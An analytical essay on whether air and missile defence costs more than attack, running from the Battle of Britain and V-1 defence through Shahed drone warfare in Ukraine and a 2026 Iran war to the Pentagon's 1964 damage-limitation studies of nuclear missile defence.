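Baldwin's argument about searching the sky did fail, at least in daylight. Coastal radar stations could detect aircraft still over the sea, and observers on the ground followed them inland. Control rooms combined the reports and directed fighters to the raid by radio. Pilots no longer had to search 100 cubic miles of air and could wait on the ground until there was something to attack. The new radar would have been of little use without the organisation that turned a sighting into an order within minutes.

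Hugh Dowding, who commanded the British fighters, dated the Battle of Britain from 10 July 1940 in a despatch published in The London Gazette, and recalled having 59 squadrons "in various stages of efficiency". By the end of October the Germans had lost about 1,700 aircraft and Dowding's command about 900. Britain did better than this count suggests, because many of the German losses were bombers with two engines and a crew of four or five, while a British fighter had one engine and one pilot. But in September the Germans turned to bombing by night, and most of their night bombers got through that winter because radar could bring a fighter near a bomber but the pilot usually could not see it.

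A defence against bombers can work even if most of them get through, because the attacker needs the same aircraft and crews for later raids. If a force loses 5 per cent on each raid, only 28 per cent of the original crews are left after 25 raids, the length of an American bomber crew's tour in 1943. If it loses 20 per cent, fewer than one crew in 200 is left. On 14 October 1943 the Americans sent 291 bombers to the German town of Schweinfurt in daylight and lost 60, just over 20 per cent. Most of the bombers reached the target, but the Americans could not sustain such losses and suspended such deep raids until they had enough long-range fighters to escort the bombers. In 1944 the escorts wore down the German fighter force, and the advantage moved back to the attacker.

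The German defence needed radar, guns and fighters across much of Europe, which by Klein's estimate placed a heavy burden on German war production.

### The flying bomb

Each V-1 flying bomb made only one flight, so the defenders could not wear down a force of crews and had to stop each bomb. Air University's *The Evolution of the Cruise Missile* reports that, after trials against 20 fighters, including a captured Spitfire, the Germans expected to lose only about 10 per cent of the bombs. The V-1 crossed the English coast at about 340 miles an hour, which left fighters some six minutes to catch it. It usually flew between 2,000 and 3,000 feet, too high for light guns and too low for the crews of heavy guns to turn them fast enough.

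The V-1 was certainly cheap, but estimates of its cost differ. The National Interest's *Why London Refused to Be Broken by Hitler's 30,000 V-1 ‘Buzz Bombs’* gives a figure of 5,000 Reichsmarks. Other estimates run from $500 to $4,000, and an American copy cost $8,620. Estimates of the labour vary even more, from 280 hours to 3,500 for the ten-thousandth bomb off the line. The Germans also used slave labour from concentration camps, so a price in marks doesn't reflect the lives lost in building the weapon.

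The share of flying bombs that reached London fell steadily. These figures come from *The Flying-Bomb Offensive*, an appendix to Basil Collier's official history of Britain's air defence. They are percentages of the bombs that the defenders observed, because many others crashed soon after launch.

| Period | Launched | Observed | Destroyed | Reached London |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June to 15 July 1944 | 4,361 | 2,934 | 42% | 43% |
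| 16 July to 5 September 1944 | 4,656 | 3,791 | 59% | 28% |
| 16 September 1944 to 14 January 1945 | 1,200 | 638 | 63% | 10% |
| 3 to 29 March 1945 | 275 | 125 | 73% | 10% |

Most of the early improvement came from the guns, which destroyed 9 per cent of the bombs observed in the first period and 32 per cent in the second. According to Collier's chapter *The Flying Bomb*, the guns did badly at first because most of them stood on the hills south of London, where fighters were also operating. Gunners had to hold their fire when a fighter came near, and pilots chasing a bomb sometimes flew into the shells. Many of the bombs that the guns hit in the London area still exploded on the ground.

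On 13 July Air Marshal Roderic Hill, who commanded the defences, decided to move the guns to the coast and keep fighters out of their way. The move was a gamble because fighters had scored 883 of the 1,192 successes so far, and it would split the area where they operated in two. Hill did not wait for permission, and the Air Staff made clear that his reputation depended on the result. The heavy guns were ready to fire again within four days. The move involved 23,000 people and 60,000 tons of stores and ammunition.

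New American equipment was arriving at the same time, including a radar set for aiming the guns and the proximity fuse, which explodes a shell near its target. Air University estimates that this fuse was about five times as effective as the older kinds. The gunners could hardly have used it freely inland, because a shell that missed and then failed to destroy itself could kill people below, but on the coast they were firing mostly over the sea. By the last days of the launches from France, the defenders were destroying 83 per cent of the bombs. On 28 August, their best day, they brought down 90 out of 97 by Collier's count, which is slightly lower than the one reported at the time.

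The V-1 also lacked some of the advantages that make defence expensive. It flew straight from launching ramps in known areas to one very large target, so the defenders could concentrate their guns in a narrow belt. On 24 December 1944 the Germans instead launched about 50 V-1s towards Manchester from aircraft over the North Sea. Thirty crossed the coast, and the defenders shot down none of them. The bombs were so inaccurate that only one reached Manchester itself, but the attack killed 37 people. With more aircraft and better guidance, Germany could have forced Britain to defend many more cities.

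### What the flying bomb cost each side

A British Air Ministry study dated 4 November 1944 expressed the Allies' costs as multiples of German spending, which it based on an assumed 8,000 launches. Air University gives the results.

| Cost to the Allies | German spending = 1 |
|---|---|
| Damage and lost production | 1.46 |
| Bombing of V-1 targets | 1.88 |
| Fighters | 0.30 |
| Static defences, such as guns and balloons | 0.16 |
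| Total | 3.80 |

Air University estimates that including the defence of Belgian cities and the full German costs would lower the total to about 3. Both totals seem to favour the attacker strongly, but they add the damage done by the bombs that arrived to the money spent on stopping the others, so neither is a cost-exchange ratio. Excluding the damage, the Allies spent 2.34 times as much as the Germans, and four fifths of that went on bombing launching sites, depots and factories. The fighters, guns and balloons together cost only 0.46 times what the Germans spent.

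Those defences were probably well worth their cost. In the main offensive, up to 5 September, 72 per cent of the bombs that escaped them reached London. At that rate, about 2,480 of the 3,463 bombs they destroyed would also have reached it, slightly more than the 2,340 that did. If these had done the same average damage, the extra loss would have been about 1.55, roughly three times the 0.46 spent on the defences. This overstates the loss prevented, since some bombs did harm where they were shot down, but the margin is large.

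The bombing is much harder to justify. By the same reckoning, it had to keep about 3,000 more V-1s from reaching London to repay its cost, which means preventing more than 11,000 launches. The Germans launched about 9,000 in the whole main offensive, which lasted nearly three months. Some writers believe Allied air attacks delayed the campaign by at least three months, and if so the bombing came fairly close to paying for itself. Collier thinks technical troubles would have kept the Germans from starting more than a few weeks earlier anyway, and he judges the return on the bombing poor. The senior bomber commanders had doubted the value of hitting launching sites, but political pressure to act against the V-1 was intense.

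Active defence became cheaper as well as more effective. Between mid-July and mid-August the number of heavy guns roughly doubled, while the share of bombs destroyed by guns more than tripled from the first period to the second. Over the main offensive, guns and balloons destroyed nearly as many bombs as fighters did, at about half the cost. But Britain already had many of the guns, aircraft and trained crews, so a country starting with nothing would have had to spend more.

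Air University concludes that the V-1 cost the Allies more than it cost Germany, but that the Allies could afford the expense and Germany could not. Schelling's question of what else the money could have bought matters here because Germany was short of jet fighters and anti-aircraft rockets in 1944.

Nobody could stop Germany's V-2 ballistic missile once it was in the air. It cost perhaps ten to twenty times as much as the V-1, according to The National Interest, though the estimates that Air University collected range from three to 96 times. From September 1944, 518 V-2s fell in the London region, and V-2s killed 2,754 people in Britain. The attacks ended in March 1945, when Allied troops occupied the launching sites in the Netherlands.

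## Do cheap drones and missiles make air defence unaffordable?

The Shahed-136 is an Iranian-designed flying bomb, much like the V-1. The European Policy Centre's *The new economics of warfare* (2026) puts the price of a Shahed in March at $20,000 to $50,000, against roughly $4 million for a Patriot, the American interceptor that many countries rely on to stop missiles. A defender who fires one Patriot at every Shahed therefore spends 80 to 200 times as much as the attacker.

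Defenders have found much cheaper ways to stop slow drones, so the many commentators who have concluded from such figures that air defence is becoming unaffordable are wrong about those drones. They are closer to right about ballistic missiles, which climb high under rocket power and then fall at several times the speed of sound, and about the jet-powered drones that Russia began using in large numbers in the summer of 2026. Nearly all the attacks described here aimed to do damage rather than to take ground.

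### Ukraine, the Red Sea and the Gulf

Russia began sending Shaheds against Ukrainian cities in the autumn of 2022. At first Ukraine shot many of them down with missiles that cost several times as much as the drones. Later it relied more on truck-mounted machine guns, jamming and small drones that chase the Shaheds. The attacks have grown very large. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) counts 2,500 launches in a single week of May 2026. *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) reports that Ukrainian forces stopped 4,455 propeller drones and decoys, 2,688 jet-powered Shaheds and 11 ballistic missiles of the Iskander-M and KN-23 types that month.

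The share of drones and missiles that Ukraine stops depends heavily on the weapon. On 6 December the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put it at 95 to 100 per cent for ordinary Shaheds and 80 per cent for jet-powered ones, as Fenbert (2026) reports in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*. For ballistic and hypersonic missiles it was only 8 per cent from September to November, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). Ukraine stopped 26 of these, so roughly 300 got past. Drapatyi's figure for ordinary drones may be too high, because the General Staff reported 91 per cent for everything except the jets in the last full week of November, according to Vivdych's *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (2026). All these numbers come from one side in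 the war, though the Air Force data on ballistic missiles do not make its defences look good.

In the Red Sea, the defenders were mostly warships. The Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, began attacking merchant ships with drones and missiles in November 2023. By its own count, the US Navy had fired about 220 missiles and 160 main-gun shells in response by January 2025. No drone or missile is known to have hit an American warship in that time. Many shipping companies still sent their vessels around Africa because they or their insurers would not accept the remaining risk.

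The Iran war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran fired back at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states. *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, a commentary by Mark Cancian and Chris Park for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that Iran had fired more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles by the fourth day. By 30 March the Gulf states alone had reported 4,000 Shahed drones and almost 1,200 ballistic missiles, and had used at least 2,400 interceptors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sustained Iran Missile Attacks Add Pressure on US to Defend Gulf* (2026). Estimates of the share of drones and missiles stopped mostly fall between 80 and just over 90 per cent. The first phase of the war lasted 39 days. A tentative ceasefire in June soon collapsed and the fighting resumed (Stars and Stripes, 2026).

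### Why the headline ratio misleads

Defenders do not use Patriots against most Shaheds. Cancian and Park say the Gulf states and the United States generally kept Patriots for ballistic and cruise missiles, and used helicopters, aircraft and short-range weapons against drones. Others disagree. Andreas Urbanski says in *Cheap Attack, Expensive Defence*, a guest commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, that defenders fired hundreds of Patriots at Shaheds. Macdonald Amoah and colleagues, in RUSI's *Over 11,000 munitions in 16 Days of the Iran War*, mention eight Patriots for one drone.

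Such waste may well have happened, but the totals suggest it was rare. Defenders commonly fire two interceptors at a ballistic missile. At that rate, the 1,200 missiles aimed at the Gulf would have used up all 2,400 interceptors, leaving none for the 4,000 drones. Even if the true number of interceptors was several hundred higher, defenders could have fired them at only a small minority of the drones. Other estimates of the cost of an interception are accordingly lower. Analysts in Middle East Eye's *Iranian drones cost a fraction of air defences* put it at 20 times the price of the drone, and an American drone manufacturer told The News that it was at least 10 times and perhaps 60 or 70.

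A comparison of prices also omits the value of what the drone would have hit. The radar that guides THAAD, an American system against high-flying ballistic missiles, can cost more than $1 billion. A $4 million interceptor that never misses is worth firing at any drone with more than a 0.4 per cent chance of destroying such a radar. The European Policy Centre reports that Iranian drones costing about $30,000 each disabled two of these radars, and calls this a cost-exchange ratio of more than 30,000 to one. But that ratio uses the value of the radar instead of the cost of defending it, and a few guns beside each radar might have been enough to defend it.

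*The American Military's Center of Gravity*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, estimates that four kinds of interceptor made up 10.5 per cent of the rounds that American forces fired in the first weeks of the war and 76.4 per cent of the cost. Its totals imply that the United States spent about $3.20 on defensive munitions for every dollar on offensive ones. The paper gives this figure as $27.45, but it seems to have compared the average price of a defensive round with that of an offensive one. Neither figure includes what Iran spent.

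*Burn Rate* (Cicurel, 2025) estimates that in an earlier round of fighting, in June 2025, the missiles Iran fired at Israel and at an American base cost $1.1 billion to $6.6 billion, and that the war was probably more expensive for Iran than for the United States or Israel. Cicurel finds the difference clearest as a share of GDP per person, although, as Schelling argued, national income is a doubtful basis for comparing enemies' costs. The sixfold range makes the result uncertain. Still, a missile that can reach Israel is much larger than a Shahed, so it is not necessarily cheap.

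Production may limit air defence more than money does. The United States had used about 1,500 Patriot missiles by late August 2026, according to Gulf News' *Iran war has burned through 65% of US Patriot missiles, analysis says* (2026). At $4 million each they cost $6 billion, a small part of the $95 billion that the Trump administration requested for munitions in the 2027 defence budget. But POGO puts American production at about 600 a year, so the United States had used two and a half years' output in six months of war. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, has agreed to raise its annual capacity to 2,000 over seven years.

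When a defender cannot buy more interceptors in time, the purchase price understates the cost of firing one. Suppose a base has 100 Patriot interceptors and expects 50 ballistic missiles before the next delivery. Two Patriots always stop a missile, and a missile that gets through does $40 million of damage. Every two Patriots fired at drones will later let one missile through, so firing one Patriot at a drone costs $20 million, five times its purchase price. The commander should accept a hit from a drone that would do less than $20 million of damage.

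Munitions can also cost more to replace than they did to buy. Amoah and colleagues report that the US Navy needed over $2 billion to replace $1 billion of munitions used in the Red Sea.

### Empty magazines and damaged radars

CSIS estimates that American forces had used about two thirds of their prewar Patriots and half of their THAAD interceptors by November 2026, according to J News Network's *Iran war drained key U.S. missile stockpiles and created a range problem* (2026). The real stocks are secret. President Trump has denied a shortage, but a lack of interceptors reportedly persuaded him in July to call off a major attack on Iran, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026). CSIS does not expect the Patriot stock to recover until mid-2029, Axios reported in *Here's what's at stake if the U.S. really is low on munitions* (2026). Some Gulf states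 were in a worse position within weeks. JINSA, an American institute that works on US and Israeli security, estimated in March that Bahrain might have fired up to 87 per cent of its Patriots, and Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates about three quarters.

The shortage matters most against ballistic missiles because nothing cheaper will stop them. In *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, CSIS found no good alternative to Patriot and THAAD. Navy ships carry suitable interceptors but are generally too far away. The SM-3, the navy's interceptor for ballistic missiles, also costs $28.7 million, according to Small Wars Journal's *The U.S. Munitions Problem* (2026). The European Policy Centre estimates that some of Iran's short-range ballistic missiles cost a few hundred thousand dollars each. If one costs $300,000 and the defender fires two Patriots at it, the defender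 spends about 27 times as much as the attacker. The headline ratio for drones is much higher, but defenders can use cheaper weapons against drones.

Ukraine's 8 per cent is some indication of what happens when interceptors run out. Ukraine depends on the same Patriots as the Gulf, and Small Wars Journal (2026) reported in March that European officials feared Gulf demand would slow deliveries. Fenbert attributes the heavy civilian losses of 2026 to jet drones and to frequent ballistic strikes through gaps in the defences. The United Nations counted 95 per cent more civilian deaths in October than a year earlier.

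Losing a radar makes later attacks harder to stop. According to Amoah and colleagues, Iran damaged at least a dozen American and allied radars and satellite terminals. Crews who cannot track a missile well have to fire more interceptors to be confident of hitting it, sometimes 10 or 11 at a single missile, according to the commentary. At $4 million each, those interceptors cost at least $40 million, when two Patriots costing $8 million in total might have been enough. A $30,000 drone that disables a radar can therefore cost the defender far more in extra interceptors than in repairs.

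### Cheaper ways to stop a drone

The table compares the price of one shot with that of a $35,000 Shahed, the middle of the usual range. The price of the guided rocket, which aircraft fire at drones, is from *$20,000 Iranian drones are testing $4 million US Patriots* in NE Herald, a regional newspaper. The price of the Merops interceptor drone is from Small Wars Journal, and the makers of the Sting, a smaller interceptor drone, gave its price to Fox News. The laser's $3 is what the Pentagon hoped to achieve, according to the Oman Observer's *How Iran's low-tech drones have cost the US*. Amoah and colleagues estimate that the coalition against Iran fired 509,500 gun rounds in 16 days for about $25 million, or $49 a round, and the price in the table is for an assumed burst of 300.

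| Means of defence | Price of one shot | Price divided by that of the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot | $4 million | 114 |
| Guided rocket | $20,000–30,000 | 0.6–0.9 |
| Merops interceptor drone | under $20,000 | under 0.6 |
| Burst of 300 gun rounds | $15,000 | 0.4 |
| Sting interceptor drone | from $1,400 | 0.04 |
| Laser | $3 (planned) | under 0.001 |

Every method except the Patriot costs less per shot than the drone. But these prices exclude missed shots, crews, radars and, for the rockets, aircraft flying hours.

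Guns are the oldest of these methods and have the shortest range, so they suit an airbase or a power station much better than a city. TRT World describes the American C-RAM, a fast-firing gun for defending bases, as a last resort against drones less than a mile from their target. A gun with a range of one mile covers about three square miles. Kyiv has an area of more than 300 square miles, so covering it would take over 100 guns, even if their coverage never overlapped.

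Jamming costs almost nothing per drone, because one jammer can affect every drone within range. A Shahed steers partly by satellite navigation, and a transmitter on the ground can drown out the signal or replace it with a false one, which sends the drone off course. The attacker can respond with better antennas or with guidance that does not need satellites. Even when jamming works, a drone sent off course may still hit a house.

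Interceptor drones made the greatest difference in Ukraine. A radar finds the Shahed, a pilot on the ground steers a small, fast drone towards it, and the pilot or the drone's software then uses a camera to guide the drone to its target. Harasym and colleagues report that Ukrainian crews flew nearly 55 per cent more of these missions in March 2026 than in February, and that interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 drones by May. Russian launches then fell noticeably. The makers of the Sting interceptor told Fox News that its success rate had risen from about 70 per cent to 90 per cent as pilots and radar teams gained experience. If the manufacturer's figure is right, the interceptors needed for one kill cost less than $1,600 on average.

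The crew can easily cost more than the interceptor. Suppose a team with a vehicle and a share of a radar costs $500,000 a year. If it brings down 20 Shaheds, each kill costs about $27,000, still less than the drone. If it guards a quiet district and brings down only five, each kill costs over $100,000, and the attacker has the advantage again. Good information about where the drones are heading helps keep teams from sitting idle, as British control rooms did for fighter pilots in 1940. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI, 2025) argues on similar grounds that countries need to standardise equipment and share data as well as search for a cheap interceptor.

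Lasers have so far disappointed. The Pentagon spent over $1 billion on research into such weapons in the 2024 fiscal year, and the Oman Observer lists them among failed attempts to cut the cost per shot. Amoah and colleagues say that defenders used lasers against Iran's attacks, but give no results. The $3 cost per shot covers little more than electricity. If a laser costs $20 million and destroys 100 drones before it wears out or becomes obsolete, each kill costs $200,000. A laser also has to hold its beam on one drone at a time, and cloud or dust weakens the beam.

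A defender can instead attack the launchers and factories. One bomb that destroys a launcher may save many interceptors. By the 16th day of the Iran war the Israeli military said it had disabled 70 per cent of Iran's ballistic missile launchers, and Iranian attacks had fallen by 80 to 90 per cent from their peak. Bombing was affordable because American aircraft had gained control of the air over large parts of Iran and could drop guided bombs at short range. Cancian and Park estimate that such a bomb costs less than $100,000, compared with about $3.5 million for a long-range missile such as the Tomahawk.

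It is uncertain how much of the fall was due to the bombing. Cancian and Park suggest that strikes on Iran's leaders disrupted its command, and that Iran may also have been saving its missiles. At the end of March, a month into the war, the Gulf states faced some of the heaviest ballistic missile attacks so far. Ukraine has a harder task because its aircraft cannot fly freely over Russia. It attacks Russian industry with long-range drones, but Harasym and colleagues report that Russia's drone factory at Alabuga, east of Moscow, added 340 hectares of buildings over the year.

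### Decoys, small salvos and jet engines

Attackers have changed their weapons and tactics in response. Russia sends cheap decoys along with its Shaheds. In the Gulf, Iran moved from large barrages to small, frequent ones. According to JINSA, this kept defenders on constant alert and slowly drained their stocks. The Jerusalem Post reported that Iran also fitted some missiles with cluster warheads, which scatter many small bombs. Once the warhead has opened, an interceptor can no longer stop them all.

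Russia's most effective change was to fit Shaheds with jet engines, which made many of them too fast for the interceptor drones that had worked well in the spring. According to Harasym and colleagues, Russia launched around 350 jet drones in June 2026 and 1,500 in July, and Ukraine's leaders had failed to anticipate the change. In September Russia launched 2,730, and Ukraine stopped about 55 per cent of them.

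Ukraine improved quickly, partly by using more expensive weapons. Drapatyi said that F-16 fighters now account for 40 per cent of the jet drones brought down. At October's rate, that is about 1,000 a month. Air-to-air missiles typically cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and Drapatyi said that Ukraine was having trouble getting enough of them. Ukrainian manufacturers have developed faster interceptor drones, but in October they still had to refine them and start mass production.

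Meanwhile Russia kept launching more jet drones. In the week of 22 to 28 November it sent 1,126, nearly 60 per cent of all the long-range drones it launched, and Ukraine shot down 871, according to h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). At that rate, about 1,100 would get past in a month, compared with about 1,230 in September. Ukraine had raised the share it stopped from 55 to 77 per cent, but the number getting past had fallen by only about a tenth.

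## Why did Cold War analysts find nuclear missiles cheaper to build than to stop?

Ukraine can endure a month in which about 1,100 jet drones get past its defences, but a country under nuclear attack needs much better protection. In 1964 the Pentagon tried to estimate what that protection would cost. Its analysts asked how much the United States would have to spend for a given share of its people and factories to survive a Soviet attack, and how much more it would have to spend if the Soviet Union responded by buying more missiles. Reducing the damage an attack does is called damage limitation.

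The first study, *Damage Limiting* (1964), is dated 21 January. It came from the office of Harold Brown, the Director of Defense Research and Engineering and the Pentagon's senior official for weapons research. His office produced a larger study, *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1964), in September. Glenn Kent, the Air Force general who led the work, describes it in his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (Kent, 2008). Prices below are in dollars of the time.

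### The attacker moves last

Before these studies, the Army had made its own estimate for Nike-X, a proposed system of nuclear-armed interceptors to protect American cities. According to Kent, the Army assumed that the Soviet Union would send two missiles to each target, each carrying one warhead and nine decoys that radar could not distinguish from the warhead. Each site would have 40 interceptors, enough to fire two at each of the 20 objects. If each interceptor worked half the time, a site would stop a given warhead 75 per cent of the time and both warheads 56 per cent of the time.

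Kent had taken a course at Harvard from Thomas Schelling, who told his students to think about which side has the last move. The Army had assumed the United States would have it, but Soviet planners could watch the defensive sites being built and then choose their targets. They could send a third missile to a defended city, to arrive after the site had fired its last interceptor, or attack somewhere undefended.

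Robert Prim and Thornton Read, two analysts at Bell Telephone Laboratories, had worked out how to defend against an enemy who adapts in this way. The defender sets a "price" for each city, the number of missiles the attacker must fire to be sure of destroying it, in proportion to the city's value. For a price of four, with interceptors that work half the time, the defender fires two at the first warhead, an average of 1.59 at the second, one at the third and none at the fourth. The first warhead then has a one in four chance of getting through. The second has a one in three chance, but it only matters if the first has failed, so it also adds a quarter to the attacker's chance of destroying the city. The same is true of the third and fourth. Each missile therefore adds the same expected damage, whichever defended city it is aimed at.

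This price takes 4.59 interceptors, or 45.9 if each warhead comes with nine decoys. Kent applies the method to an imaginary country in which 200 million people live in 1,600 places of unequal size. The defence would raise the number of missiles needed to destroy the places where half the people live from 400 to 1,000. With nine decoys per warhead, the defender would have to buy about 11,000 interceptors to achieve this, or 18 for each extra missile the attacker needs. Without decoys, about 1,100 interceptors would be enough.

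Defences save much less if the attacker adapts to them. The January study considered a $15.1 billion programme of shelters and active defences against attacks of small to moderate size. The programme would save up to 35 per cent of American manufacturing capacity if the Soviet Union attacked the most valuable cities first regardless of their defences, but only about 7 per cent if it planned the attack around the defences. Kent's team mostly assumed that the Soviet Union would plan around them.

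### What one more Soviet missile cost the United States

The January study was set in 1970, when the United States would have 210 million people. Each Soviet missile would carry the equivalent of five megatons and cost about $25 million, allowing for those that failed. The analysts compared spending options by how much each extra dollar would save, and started with the cheapest.

The analysts put fallout shelters first. For $5.8 billion, the government could provide enough for the whole population. If 400 missiles were fired at cities, these shelters would raise the share of people who survived from 30 to 52 per cent, or about 46 million more people. Stronger shelters that could withstand blast in the 100 largest urban areas would raise it to 60 per cent, but they would cost another $16.6 billion and would not protect factories. Interceptors would save about as many people per dollar and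 would also protect factories, so the analysts put the rest of the money into interceptors and a smaller defence against Soviet bombers, which could otherwise destroy the cities that the interceptors protected from missiles. The bomber defence added only 5 to 10 per cent to the cost of the missile defence.

Each interceptor cost $1.25 million, but the radar and other installations for each defended area cost $400 million. To defend 30 areas against an attack of 400 missiles, the best plan included $12 billion for these installations and $4.9 billion for 3,900 interceptors. Extending the defence to smaller cities was therefore expensive even before counting the interceptors. The analysts did not consider whether neighbouring areas could share radars, which might have saved money.

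They then calculated how much more the United States would have to spend on terminal defence to offset one more Soviet missile. Terminal defence meant shelters and weapons that protect the target itself. The final column divides this extra spending by the missile's $25 million price.

| Manufacturing capacity that survives | Population that survives | Cost of offsetting one more missile | Cost-exchange ratio |
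|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | $80 million | 3.2 |
| 60% | 69% | $140 million | 5.6 |
| 70% | 75% | $260 million | 10.4 |
| 80% | 82% | $500 million | 20 |

The ratio rises because a defender protects the richest areas first. To save more, the defender must extend the defence to places that contain less but still need a radar, and add interceptors where existing ones already prevent most of the damage. The $80 million figure is probably too high, because the analysts designed the defence for a 400-missile attack rather than for each size of attack. Correcting this would make the contrast between 50 and 80 per cent greater.

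Writers on missile defence often repeat that defence costs 20 times as much as attack. That claim may come from the last row of the table, though neither the study nor Kent's memoir establishes a connection. If it does, the figure applies only to terminal defence held to a very demanding standard. The Army also planned to fire 20 Nike-X interceptors at each Soviet missile, but that 20 is a number of weapons, not a cost ratio. At $1.25 million each, 20 interceptors would cost $25 million, the same as the Soviet missile, so the cost-exchange ratio excluding radars would be 1.

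### Destroying missiles in their silos

Counterforce, an attack on the enemy's weapons before they are used, was much cheaper if several missiles stood close together. In the January study, a reliable American missile cost $12 million and had a 60 per cent chance of destroying the launch site it was aimed at. If the site held three Soviet missiles, it would destroy 1.8 on average, at a cost of $6.7 million per missile destroyed. A Soviet missile cost $20 million to deploy, or $25 million after allowing for its 80 per cent reliability.

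The Soviet Union could triple the cost of counterforce by putting each missile in its own silo. An American missile would then destroy only 0.6 Soviet missiles on average, at a cost of $20 million per missile destroyed. A second shot at every silo would cost $50 million for each additional missile destroyed, because the first would already have destroyed most of them.

This table shows how much the United States, using the cheapest combination of counterforce and terminal defence, would have to spend for each additional dollar the Soviet Union spent.

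| Manufacturing capacity that survives | Three Soviet missiles per site | One Soviet missile per site |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 60% | 0.9 | 2 |
| 70% | 0.9 | 3 |

If the goal is to keep 70 per cent of manufacturing intact, counterforce reduces the ratio of US to Soviet costs from over 10 to 0.9, but dispersing the missiles raises it to 3. These ratios apply only to additional missiles that the United States could find. Only terminal defence could stop missiles on submarines or at unknown sites. When the analysts raised the number of such missiles from 100 to 250, the cost of meeting the same goal rose from $22 billion to $49 billion. The United States would therefore have to spend an extra $27 billion, nine times the $3 billion that the 150 added missiles would cost the Soviet Union.

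The analysts themselves listed one missile per silo, smaller missiles and more submarines as countermeasures. The Soviet Union adopted all three in the following years.

Counterforce can also destroy only missiles that the enemy has not yet fired. Alain Enthoven, another senior Pentagon analyst, objected that the United States did not intend to strike first, so its missiles would mostly hit empty silos. Kent replied that one warhead per silo was worth buying even if only a fifth of the silos still held a missile. That might be a good use of money, but it would not stop the missiles already launched from the other four fifths.

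### What $28 billion would buy

Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, saw the early results and ordered the larger study. The armed services supplied detailed estimates, and a contractor used census data to divide the country into circles ranked by population and industry. According to Kent, each circle had a radius of about five miles, roughly the lethal range of a one-megaton bomb, and the two most valuable were in Manhattan.

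The main example assumed that the Soviet Union would spend $37 billion on land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. By Kent's account, the United States would have to spend $28 billion for 70 per cent of its population to survive:

- $12.8 billion on missile interceptors and their radars
- about $6 billion on missiles for counterforce
- $5.2 billion on fallout shelters
- about $3 billion on bomber defence
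- about $1 billion on hunting submarines

The analysts chose these amounts so that an extra dollar would save the same number of people whichever item they spent it on. If an extra dollar saved more people on one item than on another, moving money to that item would save more lives without increasing total spending.

The total was large but not impossible. McGuire's *The Structure of Choice Between Deterrence and Defense* (1967) puts direct American spending on strategic forces at about $45 billion over the five fiscal years to 1966. The September study concluded that the United States could substantially limit damage "within reasonable costs". Its table puts the cost of the main example at $31.4 billion, slightly higher than Kent's figure.

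The published ratios were 0.8 for 70 per cent survival and 1.7 for 90 per cent. The first seems to favour the defender, which is hard to reconcile with Kent's statement that an additional unit of damage was always cheaper to create than to prevent. He explains that the figures relied on the official rouble-dollar exchange rate. Suppose a missile costs 10 million roubles, which is $11 million at the official rate, but an American factory could build it for $5 million. Using the official rate would then more than double the apparent cost of the Soviet force and cut the ratio by more than half. Kent says that when the analysts revised the Soviet costs to match American ones, the ratios rose to about 2 for 70 per cent survival and probably 6 for 90 per cent. McNamara saw the revised figures.

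The exchange rate probably does not fully explain the higher figures, though they may well be what McNamara saw. The September study states twice that it had already priced Soviet weapons in dollars as if American manufacturers had built them. A change in the exchange rate should also multiply both ratios by the same amount, but Kent's correction multiplies one by 2.5 and the other by 3.5. Kent was writing more than 40 years later and had lost many of the graphs.

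Kent's conclusion about additional spending does not depend on the correction. The 0.8 is an average, roughly total American spending divided by total Soviet spending. In the September study's table, if the Soviet Union adds $12 billion of land-based missiles to its $37 billion force, the United States must raise its spending from $31.4 billion to $47.4 billion to keep 70 per cent of the population alive. That is $1.33 for each additional Soviet dollar. For 85 per cent survival, it is $2.12. The attacker therefore has the advantage in additional spending even at the study's original prices, though by much less than 20 to 1.

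The main example also favoured the United States because it assumed that American missiles would strike while every Soviet land-based missile was still in its silo. If the Soviet Union instead fired everything at American cities first, the share of Americans who survived would fall by about 14 percentage points, or 29 million people.

### McNamara's conclusion and the ABM Treaty

Kent recalls that McNamara called this a race that the United States probably would not win and should avoid. McNamara also doubted that the public would support the programme for long, since critics would point out that 70 per cent survival meant more than 60 million dead. He proposed a treaty with the Soviet Union to restrict nationwide defences, which might later allow limits on offensive weapons. The Pentagon's main planning document for 1964 no longer listed damage limitation among its objectives.

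The cost ratio was only part of this decision. Even if every part of the defence worked, tens of millions of people would die, and the Soviet Union could raise that number by buying more missiles. The United States could instead rely on deterrence, which only required it to be sure that enough of its own missiles would survive and reach their targets.

The September study estimated that shooting down each object with a Soviet version of Nike-X would cost $2 million. An American submarine missile could carry five small warheads for each thousand pounds of payload, so stopping that payload would cost $10 million, while adding it would cost the United States about $7 million.

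American planners responded to both real and suspected Soviet defences. In the 1960s intelligence analysts suspected that about 40 sites near Tallinn, in Soviet Estonia, held missile interceptors, and estimated that each interceptor had a 20 to 80 per cent chance of success. The planners assigned 200 warheads to destroy the sites, which turned out to hold anti-aircraft missiles. Kent checked this allocation for an attack with 1,000 warheads, assuming 15 interceptors per site and an 80 per cent success rate. He found that 520 warheads would get through to other targets if the United States ignored the sites, 696 if it used 160 warheads on them, and 694 if it used 200. The planners' choice was therefore close to the best one on his assumptions.

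Soviet leaders were slow to accept McNamara's reasoning. He and President Lyndon Johnson put it to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, and Kosygin answered that defensive weapons save lives. Three months later McNamara himself announced a small missile defence, which he justified mainly by the threat from China. The arguments against a defence were weaker in China's case because it could not afford to add hundreds of missiles in response.

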